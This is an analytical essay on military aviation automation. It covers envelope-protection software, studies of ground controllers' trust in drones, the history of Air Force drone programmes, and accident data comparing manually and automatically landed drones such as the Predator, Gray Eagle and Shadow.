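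The software repeatedly asks what would happen if the aircraft began an escape manoeuvre now. In these tests the manoeuvre was a level turn of up to 180 degrees. From the answer it calculates a safety margin, *h*, which is large when the aircraft could escape easily and zero when it only just could. It then blends two commands:

command flown = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command

The weight λ equals e^(−βh), where β is a positive number that the designers choose. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot notices nothing. At the limit, λ is 1 and the software has full control. In between, the aircraft follows a mixture of the pilot's and the software's commands, so the pilot feels growing resistance instead of a sudden takeover. The designers could prove that an aircraft flying this way never leaves the safe region, provided it behaves like their simplified model.

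The pilots then attacked the limits, one at first and later several together:

1. The software held the load on the aircraft between 0.2 and 4 g while the pilot pulled back hard on the stick.
2. It enforced a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to push through each.
3. It kept the jet out of a forbidden block of airspace as the pilot flew straight at it and then tried to roll into it.
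4. It enforced combinations of these limits, in one case for ten minutes of repeated attempts to break them.

The height and airspace limits held every time. But the measured load overshot its limit by fractions of a g, because the real control surfaces responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The jet bobbed up and down when a pilot kept pushing against a height limit, and the software stepped in earlier than necessary near the floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, a hazard that none of the limits covered. Singletary, whose company commercialises this technology, and his team report a 100% success rate, but the faults are more informative. The proof could not have revealed the overshoot, because it applied to the simplified model of the aircraft.

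The bobbing also complicates the view that pilots' demands and safety go together. The team could have reduced it by taking more control from the pilot near the limit, but chose not to because it gave high priority to the pilot's authority. Singletary and colleagues also describe an older system that does take control. When it predicts that a fighter is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up by itself. Flying into the ground is the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots. They can become disoriented or pass out under high g, so they cannot always consent to the maneuver.

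### Whether ground controllers trusted drones

Ground controllers, unlike test pilots, work with a system in combat, and their reluctance to use drones looked for a time like strong evidence that crewed aircraft were safer. Between 2014 and early 2015, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed about 450 controllers and joint fires observers, soldiers who help locate targets, from all the services. They asked which type of aircraft respondents would prefer for air strikes in various scenarios. The survey used a snowball sample, in which respondents lead the researchers to others.

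The preference for a pilot overhead reached almost 90% when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high, and was 63% when the danger to both aircrew and troops was high. In interviews, controllers said they would rather have one crewed A-10 attack aircraft than ten remotely piloted aircraft. The researchers concluded that troops wanted a pilot who shared their danger.

*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) distinguishes confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. Macdonald and Schneider also looked for signs that experience changed people's minds. On average, drones were involved in only 20% of the strikes respondents had controlled. Respondents above that average were slightly more favourable to drones, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten (p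 = 0.308). Having controlled an armed drone in combat made no significant difference.

Contact with the crews may have mattered more. Respondents had met the crew in person beforehand 12% of the time for crewed aircraft and 6% of the time for drones, and had spoken with them by phone 30% and 13% of the time, respectively. Among those with more than average contact with drone crews, the preference for drones doubled, but this result was also not statistically significant (p = 0.1146). It is therefore unclear whether familiarity increased trust. Macdonald and Schneider said they had not tried to establish whether the controllers' perceptions were correct.

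Jon Askonas, a political scientist, and Colby Howard, a former Marine ground controller, attributed the distrust to unfamiliarity in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (2018). They pointed out that few controllers outside special operations could have worked with armed drones before about 2010, and that the Marines still had none of their own. They compared the A-10 question to asking a cavalryman in 1913 whether he wanted one horse or ten horseless carriages. They also disputed the idea that shared danger makes a pilot more reliable, arguing that a pilot who is not at risk can ignore the danger to the aircraft and stay.

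Their most direct evidence about safety is a count of friendly-fire incidents involving American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, with one by a drone and dozens by crewed aircraft. They concede that the comparison is inexact because there were more crewed aircraft. Drones made about 7% of American air strikes in the region in 2015 and 9% in 2016. If they had made 8% throughout the wars and had erred exactly as often as crewed aircraft, then 24 incidents by crewed aircraft would imply roughly two by drones. The difference between one and two is too small to be meaningful, and drones may have made a smaller share of strikes in earlier years, which would lower the expected number. The count does not support the fear that drones were more dangerous, but it cannot show that they were safer.

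Nine officers, most of them from drone units and including Blair and Byrnes, argued in a longer rebuttal, *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018), that the war against the Islamic State had made the survey out of date. In Raqqa, Syria, one commander described endless demand for drone strikes as allied fighters retook the city block by block. In Sirte, Libya, more than 70% of Reaper strikes were "danger close", near enough to injure friendly troops, and some landed within 25 metres of them. Around Manbij, Syria, drones fired more than 300 Hellfire missiles and carried out about 40% of the coalition's strikes.

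They also criticised the method. Fires observers are not qualified to direct air strikes. About half of Marine controllers are aviators from crewed aircraft, which undercuts the claim that respondents had no stake in the answer. Snowball sampling tends to gather people who know and agree with one another, but Macdonald and Schneider's statistical test assumes a random sample. These objections are sound, and they also weaken the slight evidence that contact with crews helped.

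The combat figures show that controllers were willing to use drones at very close range, which is what Macdonald and Schneider meant by trust. But controllers may still have preferred crewed aircraft and chosen drones for the Hellfire missile, whose small warhead suited street fighting, as the officers stress. The number of strikes near friendly troops shows how much risk commanders accepted, but it doesn't measure safety without a count of how many of those strikes went wrong.

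One detail in the rebuttal supports the case for caution. Anderson and colleagues report that since 2001, Air Force Predator crews had received less than 4% as much training time per flight hour as fighter crews, and about 17% as much as transport crews. Part of that gap exists because drones flew so many combat hours. Still, controllers who were wary of early drone crews may have noticed a real weakness, even if they blamed the empty cockpit for it. If so, better training was the remedy, and the distrust should have faded as crews improved. Neither side measured crew performance, so this explanation remains a guess.

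### Drone wingmen and overloaded pilots

Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet drones that will fly with crewed fighters and take orders from their pilots, have raised the same questions again. An F-22 pilot controlled one in flight for the first time in early October 2026 (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The Air Force has ordered two designs into production and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032.

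Much of the debate is about how to make pilots trust autonomous systems. Frank Kendall, who was Air Force secretary until January 2025, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while AI flew it at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The ride showed that he trusted the aircraft, but it added only one flight to the evidence that his trust was justified. Two years later he argued that operators should build trust gradually, through simulations and exercises (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, adds that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions.

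A pilot can make a fatal mistake in simulation and try again. But the first X-62A flights differed from the simulations in some respects, and a pilot who has learned to trust a simulated wingman may also trust the real one in conditions where it behaves differently. The useful goal is calibration, meaning that pilots trust the machine as much as its reliability in a given situation warrants. DARPA took a step in this direction by fitting L-29 training jets with sensors that recorded pilots' bodily responses while the pilots managed the wider battle and AI did the dogfighting. These readings indicate whether a pilot trusts the AI, but someone still has to compare them with how often the AI is right.

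The other worry is that pilots may be unable to control the drones at all, whether or not they trust them. On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned that the service could end up "drowning people in the data" once it had connected everything (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). Cropsey said mental workload was already overwhelming operators. He wants the pilot's decisions to be as intuitive as using a phone, and the trial and error to happen in simulation before lives depend on it.

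Nobody has settled how many drones one pilot will direct, but proposals have ranged from three to eight. If each drone needed one five-second decision a minute, three drones would take up 15 seconds of every minute. Eight would take up 40, leaving the pilot 20 seconds to fly a fighter in combat. The pilot might still be required to approve every attack, but would have little time to do anything except agree. Patriot missile crews have long faced a similar problem.

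Cropsey's remedy also has a drawback. Software keeps the display simple by deciding what to leave out, so some of the judgment passes from the pilot to whoever designs the display. Pilots who ask for final authority over eight drones may therefore be asking for something they can't exercise, and their request alone is poor evidence of what would be safe. Better evidence would come from programming mistakes into simulated drones and counting how many the pilots catch when directing three drones and when directing eight.

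## The view that technology and money mattered more than resistance

Thomas Ehrhard, a retired Air Force colonel, concluded that pilots' opinions of drones made little difference, whereas both critics and defenders of the pilots assume they made a large one. *Air Force UAVs* (Ehrhard, 2010) uses declassified documents and interviews to trace the service's programmes for drones, or unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs), from about 1960 to 2000. Ehrhard looked for cases in which Air Force pilots had obstructed drones and found "none of any consequence". By his account, the service pursued drones eagerly, often in secret, and dropped them when they cost too much or when a satellite or a crewed aircraft did the job better.

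Ehrhard was not a neutral judge, since he was special assistant to the Air Force's chief of staff when the Mitchell Institute, founded by the Air Force Association, published the study. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big UAV Lie, Demolished* welcomed it as proof that fighter pilots had never resisted drones. But he had done the research for a doctorate before he took that post, and he included a good deal of evidence against his conclusion.

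### Secret money and the Lightning Bug

In May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane, and the Soviet Union put the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, on trial. Drones carry no pilot who could be captured. In 1961 the Kennedy administration created the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) to manage spy satellites and aircraft. The government kept the office's name secret until 1992. Ehrhard calls the NRO the Air Force's "rich uncle". Between 1960 and 2000, intelligence agencies paid for more than 40% of American investment in drones, twice as much as the next largest contributor.

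Its main product was the Lightning Bug, a jet-powered target drone that engineers had refitted with a camera. A DC-130 transport released it in flight, and operators on board monitored it as it followed a programmed route. At first it came down by parachute, but from 1966 a helicopter caught it in mid-air because the heavier models were damaged too badly when they landed. Technicians then had to develop the film, so commanders waited days for useful intelligence.

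Air Force drones flew more than 3,400 combat sorties in the Vietnam era. During the bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972, when cloud kept most crewed reconnaissance aircraft away, drones made 77 flights to photograph the damage, compared with 12 by crewed RF-4C jets. In February 1966, a drone sent as bait drew fire from an anti-aircraft missile battery and transmitted the missile's guidance and fusing signals until the explosion destroyed it. Engineers used the recording to build jammers that protected crewed aircraft.

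But before the 1973 ceasefire the drones photographed less than half of their planned targets, mainly because they got lost. Their navigation system drifted by about 3% of the distance flown, so a drone might be six miles off course after a 200-mile approach and nine miles off after another 100 miles of taking pictures. The error mattered little from 50,000 feet, but a low-flying drone had to pass within a mile of its target. The programme was also expensive, at about $1.1 billion ($5.8 billion in 2010 dollars) before operating costs.

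Ehrhard's history of the Lightning Bug does describe resistance. When NRO officers went looking for a unit to fly the drone in 1962, the head of Tactical Air Command, which ran the fighters, "wanted no part of unmanned aircraft", according to the lead briefer. Several offices in Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, also refused before one of its generals, William Blanchard, accepted immediately. General John Ryan, ordered by his superior to see the drones, flew to Florida, touched one, swore at it and flew home. Yet Ryan came to rely on them during the war, and as chief of staff from 1969 he led a large expansion. By 1972 the Air Force was directing 14 of the Pentagon's 16 major drone programmes. Pilots were often hostile at first, but their hostility faded once the drones proved useful. That supports Ehrhard's view, although the programme might have ended in 1962 if Blanchard had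 also refused.

### Why the next drones failed

The Air Force and the NRO spent heavily on successors to the Lightning Bug, and none of them entered lasting service.

| Drone | Intended job | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| D-21 | Photograph Chinese nuclear sites at more than three times the speed of sound | All four missions failed, and overflights of China stopped in 1971 |
| Compass Arrow | Reach the same sites at 80,000 feet | Twenty aircraft cost $250 million and never flew a mission |
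| Compass Dwell | Watch Soviet-bloc forces in Europe for a day at a time | European air traffic authorities would not clear regular flights |
| Compass Cope | Locate Soviet radars from high altitude | Costs doubled, two crashed, and planners preferred the crewed U-2 |
| BGM-34C | Low-level reconnaissance, jamming and bombing | It cost too much to run, and an arms treaty would have counted it as a cruise missile |

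The BGM-34C drone would have cost far more per flight than a crewed attack aircraft. Planners needed at least 18 jamming flights a day, which would have taken eight launch aircraft, 25 recovery helicopters and $35.3 million a year. A wing of 72 A-10 attack aircraft cost $16 million a year and could make hundreds of flights a day. Even at 200 a day, each A-10 flight would have cost about one twenty-fifth as much. However, the A-10 did a different job, and the comparison leaves out pilot deaths. Planners wanted drones because they expected terrible losses in a European war.

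Satellites could photograph China without violating its airspace, which made drones less attractive for spying. The new stealth fighter took over the most dangerous bombing missions, and its pilot did not depend on a radio link that an enemy could jam. A 1988 treaty between Washington and Moscow also banned ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges of about 310 to 3,410 miles, and American officials read the ban as covering armed drones. The treaty was still in force when Predators began firing missiles in Afghanistan in 2001, so it was a weaker barrier than those officials believed.

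Ehrhard lists air traffic rules among the outside obstacles, but he also calls them "pilot-centered". They required an aircraft to see and avoid others, which assumed someone was in the cockpit. Pilots' ways of working could therefore hold back a drone even if no pilot objected to it. The rules also addressed a real danger, because Compass Dwell had no one on board to look out for airliners.

The cruise missile is harder to fit into Ehrhard's account. He says the Air Force resisted the air-launched version because it competed with the B-1 bomber, and that civilian officials forced it on the bomber pilots who ran the service. This fits Scharre's theory, since delivering nuclear weapons was the bomber pilots' central job. Most of the drones Ehrhard studied did reconnaissance, which he says warriors tended to neglect in peacetime. Pilots may have tolerated these drones partly because reconnaissance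 mattered less to them.

### Gates and the aircraft nobody would pay for

In 2008 Robert Gates, then defence secretary, complained that in 1992, when he was director of the CIA, "the Air Force would not co-fund with CIA a vehicle without a pilot". If the Air Force turned down a sound aircraft only because it had no cockpit, that would be a clear case of obstruction.

Gates did not name the aircraft, but the preface to Ehrhard's study suggests it was the Advanced Airborne Reconnaissance System (AARS), a huge stealthy drone for tracking the Soviet Union's mobile nuclear missiles. Satellites and fast spy planes passed over too quickly to follow a moving launcher, so the drone was meant to circle for up to 40 hours. Each agency that supported it added requirements, and its last manager, David Kier, said it had to "do everything but milk the cow". The largest version reportedly had a wingspan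 of 250 feet, and eight would have cost $10 billion.

By 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed and the Air Force had dissolved Strategic Air Command, the drone's main military customer. The Air Force withdrew its share of the funding, which was a defensible budget decision, and the intelligence agencies ended the programme that December.

The Air Force did not reject all pilotless aircraft at the time, either. It wanted a smaller reconnaissance drone, the Medium Range UAV, and planned to put 20 in each of five squadrons of crewed F-16s. It kept asking for the drone for months in 1993, even after it had cancelled the drone's main camera system and the Navy had withdrawn, until a Pentagon official ended the project.

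Still, resistance within the Air Force may have played some part in the fate of AARS. Air Force officials reportedly distrusted the drone's autonomy so much that they insisted on a pilot in the prototype and a removable cockpit in the final design. The B-2 bomber and the Milstar communications satellite, which would have helped to hunt the same missiles, survived the end of the Cold War because groups inside the Air Force fought for them. Ehrhard concedes that AARS could also have been useful after the Cold War. By the end of 1993, he writes, drones had no group inside the Air Force to fight for them and lacked support from the people who would operate them. The Navy's QH-50 had lacked such backers too.

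The preface may also be wrong about which aircraft Gates meant. If he meant something smaller and cheaper, the excesses of AARS don't explain the case he described. Richard Whittle, who interviewed the Predator's creators, wrote in Breaking Defense that most of them were "iconoclasts, resisted at nearly every turn" by institutions that later embraced the aircraft. Ehrhard himself says the services would never have built the Predator on their own.

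His account implies that pilots' reluctance neither caused nor prevented many deaths before the 1990s, because there was seldom a dependable drone for them to hold back. If so, safety came mainly from better machines. For example, when a fault jammed the rudder of the experimental Condor drone of the 1980s at full deflection, the flight software adjusted the other control surfaces and landed it without incident.

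But Ehrhard also gives experienced aviators some of the credit. The Lightning Bug's first seven missions over China produced only two reels of film, and the unit lost several drones. Strategic Air Command sent its senior maintenance officer to fix the operation or close it, and put a wing commander in charge. Early in the mid-air recovery programme, 40% of the drones were lost during recovery, but by 1972 more than 98% of recoveries succeeded. Practice and a standard model of drone also contributed, so Ehrhard's evidence cannot show how much of the improvement came from the aviators' standards.

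### Choosing instead of blocking

The Air Force spent almost $13 billion, in 2010 dollars, on the stealth fighter and its bombing role, compared with nearly $50 million, in 1970s dollars, on strike drones in the mid-1970s. Ehrhard argues that spending as much on drones would not have produced a similar breakthrough, and he is probably right given the weak radio links of the time. But people still had to decide which technical problems deserved the money.

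Schneider and Macdonald start from those decisions in *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), which covers missiles, mines, torpedoes and satellites as well as drones. According to an abstract of their talk at MIT, identities and beliefs come first and shape which capacities the military builds. Speaking at the Hoover Institution, Schneider called service identity the "number one reason" for buying some technologies over others.

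Their explanation has four parts. A service's identity sets its broad preferences but often gives little guidance about a new technology. Two beliefs supplied that guidance. One was that information technology was bringing a revolution in warfare, in which sensors and long-range weapons would find and destroy targets quickly. The other, which gained strength after Vietnam, was that the country would not support wars that killed many of its soldiers. Shocks such as the end of the Cold War or the attacks of September 2001 then made some purchases look urgent, and champions inside the government used that urgency to get their preferred systems into the budget.

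The most important champion was Andrew Marshall, who for decades ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small group that studied long-term competition. In a review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Carl Rhodes writes that Marshall's office translated Soviet research on automation in the 1980s and that Marshall cultivated junior officers who later reached senior posts. His ideas favoured missiles and other long-range precision weapons. After 2001 the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq shifted money towards drones, which could watch a target for hours without risking a crew.

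This theory has to explain why a service run by pilots bought so many unmanned aircraft. *The Hand Behind Unmanned* argues, according to Wes Hutto's review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, that the Air Force has always felt insecure about its independence, so it took over the missions before anyone else could. Even then it preferred drones that could also serve its traditional airpower roles. Missile stocks dwindled and anti-ship weapons received little priority, according to the Hoover Institution's podcast on the book. A Predator has a pilot, a crew and a mission to fly, so it fits an air force's idea of itself better than a missile does. On this account, professions influenced which unmanned systems the country bought more than whether it bought any.

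Hutto finds the causal account ambiguous and is unconvinced by the role it gives the champions. Their projects stalled whenever events did not suit them, which suggests that the wars mattered more than the champions did. Schneider and Macdonald argue that two decades of buying drones for counter-insurgency left the country short of weapons for a war with a major power, but Hutto notes that they do not say whether anyone is to blame. Rhodes accepts that service culture was a greater barrier than arguments about capability, but thinks Schneider and Macdonald say too little about demand. The Predator was not especially advanced, but commanders wanted it because it could stay over a target, day after day, for longer than crewed aircraft could. Rhodes adds that armed forces adapt faster in wartime, when culture and purchasing rules have less influence.

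Ehrhard also thought that interest in drones depended on war. In a 2010 talk reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said this interest was cyclical and might fall when American forces left Afghanistan. They left in 2021, but the Air Force went on to order its drone wingmen. There was no general decline, perhaps because the threat from China had become a new reason to buy drones.

### The Predator and the CIA

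In a review for a CIA journal, Robert Coventry raises the most serious objection to *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, which is that it leaves out the intelligence agencies' role in the Balkan wars and after September 2001, above all with the Predator. He concludes that the book's thesis remains "untested against its most promising case".

In 1993 the CIA's director, James Woolsey, held a meeting on how to get aerial coverage of the fighting in Bosnia, according to the agency's *Intel Officers Bookshelf*. The CIA chose the Gnat 750, a small drone that was nearly ready because its maker had been building it for Turkey. The larger Predator was based on the same design, and the Pentagon's civilian and joint staffs developed it with almost no input from the military services. Its satellite navigation and satellite radio link removed two of the weaknesses of earlier drones. It was flying over the Balkans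 a year after its first flight.

Part of this history supports the technology view, since a customer with an urgent need and money bought a drone as soon as satellites made it practical. But rivalry and one general's judgement decided who would own the Predator. The Air Force declined to run the first Predator operations over Bosnia, then made an all-out bid for the aircraft within months, according to Ehrhard. The aircraft had hardly changed, but it had proved itself in combat, Congress liked it, and the Army looked likely to get it. General Fogleman, who led the bid, said that if the Army took it, "they would just screw it up".

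The CIA's use of the armed Predator also shows the risk of an outsider moving faster than the services. On 7 October 2001 the agency flew one over Afghanistan without the knowledge of Lieutenant General Charles Wald, who was coordinating the air war and was responsible for keeping aircraft and strikes apart. The drone fired in a botched attempt to kill the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of an insider account of the programme.

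Comparing several programmes makes it easier to separate these causes. In *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015*, Robert Grant (2020), an Air Force officer, examined ten cases from the Air Force and Navy, including the Predator, the Reaper, the Navy's Pioneer and its experimental carrier drones. He asked why the most capable drones had not entered service even though the money, technology and need all seemed to exist. He found that the services adopted a drone when it had steady funding and solved a military problem that existing systems did not. Ideas and culture strengthened or weakened those tendencies but did not determine the result.

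Grant's answer is more persuasive than either single explanation, but he chose the ten programmes himself, and they are too few to show precisely how much each cause mattered. Steady funding also depends partly on whether a service wants the aircraft. Grant writes in his introduction that civilian leaders, exasperated by problems in the wars, dismissed the Air Force's chiefs in 2008, which changed its approach to drones. The official reason for the dismissals was poor handling of nuclear weapons and parts, but if Grant is right about their effect, a change of leaders could alter adoption while the technology stayed much the same.

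If professions mainly influenced which systems the military bought, accident rates miss part of the professions' effect on safety, because they cover only those systems. Buying remotely piloted aircraft kept crews out of enemy fire and left a person to decide on each shot. It also left the military with fewer long-range missiles for a war with a major power, so crews in such a war might have to fly closer to enemy defences. Schneider and Macdonald trace these choices to identity, beliefs and events, so a safer outcome would not by itself be evidence of professional caution. For the drones that entered service in large numbers, accident records are a more direct test of whether trained pilots made them safer.

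## Did requiring trained pilots prevent drone accidents

The Army's Gray Eagle and the Air Force's Predator were nearly the same aircraft, but the Army's enlisted operators left the landing to software, while the Air Force's officers, who were rated pilots, landed by hand. In 2009 the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer said the Air Force had crashed more often, despite its operators' pilot training, and attributed much of the difference to the Army's landing software.

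### Landing by hand and landing by radar

By then a Predator usually needed two crews. One sat at an airfield near the fighting and handled take-off and landing over a direct radio link, and the other, in Nevada, flew the rest of the mission by satellite. The Air Force kept a crew beside the runway to cut the delay in the signal, according to The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual*. The pilot had a joystick, rudder pedals and a forward camera with a 30-degree field of view. Brigadier General Guy Walsh, whose wing handled these landings at Kandahar in Afghanistan, told GCN, a magazine about government technology, that the view was like looking through a soda straw. The hardest part came at the end of a mission, when the Predator was so light that a strong crosswind could easily push it around.

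The Army's drone operators were trained specialists, but they had no flying hours in crewed aircraft. One sergeant, qualified on two types of Army drone, told The Register that experience in crewed aircraft was irrelevant to the job. According to *AF RPA Training* (Matwick, 2017), the Army's programme grew out of small remote-controlled aircraft at Fort Huachuca in Arizona, whereas the Air Force modelled its drone course on its other pilot training. Matwick, an F-16 pilot who moved to Predators and Reapers, thought that service culture explained most of the remaining difference.

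The Army's landing system worked as follows, according to GCN:

1. A small radar beside the runway tracks a transponder on the aircraft and measures its direction and height.
2. A computer compares that position with the glide slope, the sloping path that leads to a safe touchdown.
3. The software sends speed, pitch and roll commands to keep the aircraft within set limits around the path.
4. If a gust pushes the aircraft outside those limits, the system breaks off the landing, flies the aircraft back out and tries again.

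Step 4 is an automatic go-around. The system makes a decision that human pilots can get wrong, because a tired pilot who is slightly off course may continue the landing and hope to correct. An executive at AAI, which made the Army's small Shadow drone, told GCN that the Shadow had flown more than 100,000 missions with the system and that he could remember very few landing incidents it had caused. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and accident files from the Shadow's early years record more trouble.

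### The 2009 dispute

On 27 April 2009, John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing chief weapons buyer, complained that the Air Force had lost a third of the Predators it had ever bought, while the Army had lost "an insignificant fraction" of its drones. Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the American forces, reported that he had ordered the Air Force to add automatic landing as fast as possible, but that the service had left it out of its budget.

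His staff then sent reporters corrected figures. The Air Force had bought 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 of them in Class A mishaps. The staff attributed 36% of the losses, about 23 aircraft, to human error, and traced many of those errors to problems with the ground station. About 15% of the losses happened during landing.

Fifteen per cent of the 65 Predators lost in 15 years, or about ten aircraft, crashed while landing. An automatic landing system that never failed could have saved no more than that, and it could not have saved an aircraft whose engine had died. Other estimates are similar. Stars and Stripes quoted an official who said that roughly half of the human-error losses came in landing, which makes 12. Young guessed, according to Defense Daily, that automatic landing would have avoided "probably a sixth" of the losses, which makes 11. His office also forecast a 25% fall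 in Predator losses, or about 16 aircraft on the same record, but that forecast included better ground stations.

Ten Predators at $3 million to $4 million each cost $30 million to $40 million in total, which is significant but far less than the dispute made it seem. Defense Daily's report of Young's remarks linked the missing software to the loss of a third of the fleet "to crash landings", a figure about six times too high.

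The comparison with the Army was even weaker. Young's spokesman admitted that the office had no similar crash data for the Shadow, so nobody could check whether the Army's losses were insignificant.

In Defense Daily's *Air Force Defends Against Criticism On Drone Losses*, the Air Force said it was working to reduce crash landings and would eventually put automatic landing on its large drones. It could have added that its Global Hawk already took off and landed without a pilot at the controls, so it had no objection to automation in principle. It could also have said that using runway crews had already removed the satellite delay, which would otherwise have been the best safety argument for automation. The Pentagon had no estimate of what it would cost to refit the Predators, and the Air Force planned to stop buying them in fiscal 2010 and move to a fleet of Reapers.

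These are fair reasons for not refitting an ageing fleet, but they don't explain why the Reaper, which the Air Force meant to keep for decades, did not land itself until 2018.

### What the accident files blame

If landing accounted for about a seventh of the losses, the case for trained pilots depends mostly on the rest of the flight. Estimates of how often people were at fault vary widely. Anthony Tvaryanas and his Air Force colleagues reviewed 221 drone mishaps across all four services from 1994 to 2003 and found human factors in 133 of them, or 60%. Adams (2005), who reported the result in an aviation magazine, noted that a Pentagon study had put human error at 17% and that other estimates ranged from 34% to 51%.

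Much of this spread comes from definitions. The 221 mishaps included any that did more than $20,000 of damage, and Tvaryanas's team used a classification scheme that also covers the causes behind an operator's mistake, including bad supervision, poor equipment and decisions higher up. If a pilot presses the wrong button because two buttons look alike, the mishap counts under "human factors", but a stricter reader might attribute it to the design of the equipment.

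The Federal Aviation Administration, the civilian air regulator, was interested in the question because drones would one day share the sky with airliners. In *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, a review for the agency, Williams (2004) sorted the military services' accidents separately for each type of aircraft because the aircraft and their controls were so different. One accident could fall into several categories.

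| Aircraft | How it landed | Accidents | Involving human factors | Landing trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator (Air Force) | Rated pilot in a ground station | 12 | 8 (67%) | 1 landing error |
| Hunter (Army) | Operator standing beside the runway | 32 | 15 (47%) | 7 landing errors |
| Pioneer (Navy and Marines) | Operator watching the aircraft | 239 | 68 (28%) | 46 landing errors |
| Shadow (Army) | Automatic system | 24 | 5 (21%) | 6 failures of the landing system |

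The Army wanted automatic landing because landing errors accounted for 22% of Hunter accidents and 19% of Pioneer accidents. These drones' operators, called external pilots, stood outside and steered by eye with a controller like a hobbyist's. When the aircraft flew towards them, left and right were reversed.

But the automatic landing system was involved in 25% of the Shadow's accidents. Software removed the external pilot's mistakes but introduced its own failures. These percentages can't show which method was safer, because they don't account for how many landings each aircraft made, but they do show that automation had not solved the problem of landing by 2004.

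The Predator has the highest share of accidents involving human factors, although its pilots had by far the most flying experience. This is limited evidence against requiring trained pilots, because the services' accident records differ. Williams had only the Air Force's 12 Class A accidents, while the other services' lists included minor ones. Only the Air Force investigated drone accidents in detail, and an investigator who interviews the crew and replays the data will find more human mistakes than one who writes a single sentence.

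Six of the Predator's eight human-factors accidents involved a procedural error. In one, a crew taking over the aircraft from another ground station did the checklist steps out of order and switched off both the engine and the system that kept the aircraft stable. In another, the pilot accidentally started a program that wiped the aircraft's memory in flight. The key sequence that worked the Predator's lights was almost the same as the one that cut its engine. To turn off the autopilot, a pilot had to go through four menus, which took about seven seconds. Training in crewed aircraft offers little protection against controls like these, and may even hurt, because a pilot expects to take over by moving the stick.

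Highly automated aircraft had accidents that no pilot would have caused. A Shadow crashed because its landing system failed, and its damaged antenna never received the crew's command to stop the engine. When the crew then took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land, the waiting command went to that aircraft and stopped its engine. On a Navy test helicopter called Fire Scout, ground handling had damaged the antennas, so the aircraft measured its height as 2 feet while it hovered at 500. When the crew told it to land, it came down 2 feet, registered that it was on the ground and shut off its engine. A Global Hawk landed safely but then ran off the runway because a software bug had put a taxi speed of 155 knots into its mission plan.

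In each case a person with the right display could have caught the mistake. The Shadow's crew had no picture of the landing and relied on an observer to tell them when the aircraft was on the ground. Williams concluded that these aircraft "are not 'flown' but 'commanded'", and that decisions about the operators' qualifications should start from that distinction.

Tvaryanas studied the Predator again with a larger sample in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data* (Tvaryanas and Thompson, 2008), which covered all 95 mishaps and safety incidents that the Air Force recorded for the aircraft between fiscal 1997 and 2005. Crew members contributed to 48 of them. The researchers looked for failures that tended to occur together and traced how existing weaknesses, such as poor equipment or staffing, led to particular errors. They attributed most of the crew-related mishaps to problems with the organisation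 and the technology. In 57% of those mishaps, the crew had misperceived what the aircraft was doing or where it was. More practice might help a pilot cope with a narrow camera view, but widening the view requires different equipment.

Using rated pilots did not prevent these errors. The data don't show whether less experienced crews would have made more of them in the same ground stations, because the Air Force did not put such crews there for comparison.

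### Whether operators need to be pilots

The Army had studied its own crews and found no evidence that either the external pilot or the operator inside the control station needed to be a rated pilot. It judged the external pilot's job the critical one for safety, which made landing a natural task to automate. It thought rated aviators were more useful in planning and overall supervision, including maintenance and airspace management, than at the controls.

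*The Role of Human Causal Factors* (Manning, Rash and colleagues, 2004), a review by Army medical researchers, found human error in 18 of 56 Army drone accidents from fiscal 1995 to 2003, or 32%. In 11 of the 18, an individual had made an unsafe decision or slip. The researchers warned that their classification of the accidents was partly subjective and that earlier secrecy might have kept some accidents out of the database.

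Feltman, Curry and Kelley's *Review of U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Systems Accident Reports* (2018) covered all 288 reports that the Army had filed for fiscal 2011 to 2015. Investigators had found human error in 69 of them, or 24%. That share is low for aviation, where human error usually figures in 70% to 80% of accidents. It could mean that the Army's operators performed well, or equally that its drones often broke down.

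The operators' mistakes are more informative. Poor planning or losing track of the aircraft's position caused 13 of the 69 accidents, and the aircraft often flew into a hillside. Most of these happened in the mountains of Afghanistan, and 11 of the 13 were Class A or Class B, the two most expensive categories. Maintenance errors caused ten more accidents and fuelling errors caused seven. Tiredness was unlikely to be a cause, since the crews had slept about eight hours on average and had not worked long days.

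Military pilots learn early to plan routes over high ground, and they practise it constantly. The later accidents therefore fit well with the Army's earlier judgement that aviators mattered more for planning and supervision than for handling the controls. Pilots' expertise probably would have prevented some of these crashes, and could have done so even if the pilots had only planned the flights. Investigators blamed inadequate training in only one of the 69 accidents, though they suspected it in another 27.

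Feltman and colleagues also give human-error accident rates for each aircraft, which allows a rough comparison with the Air Force. The Army flew two versions of the Predator in those years, the MQ-1B and the Gray Eagle. Their accident counts and rates imply that together they flew about 295,000 hours. Human error caused or contributed to seven Class A accidents in that time, or about 2.4 per 100,000 hours.

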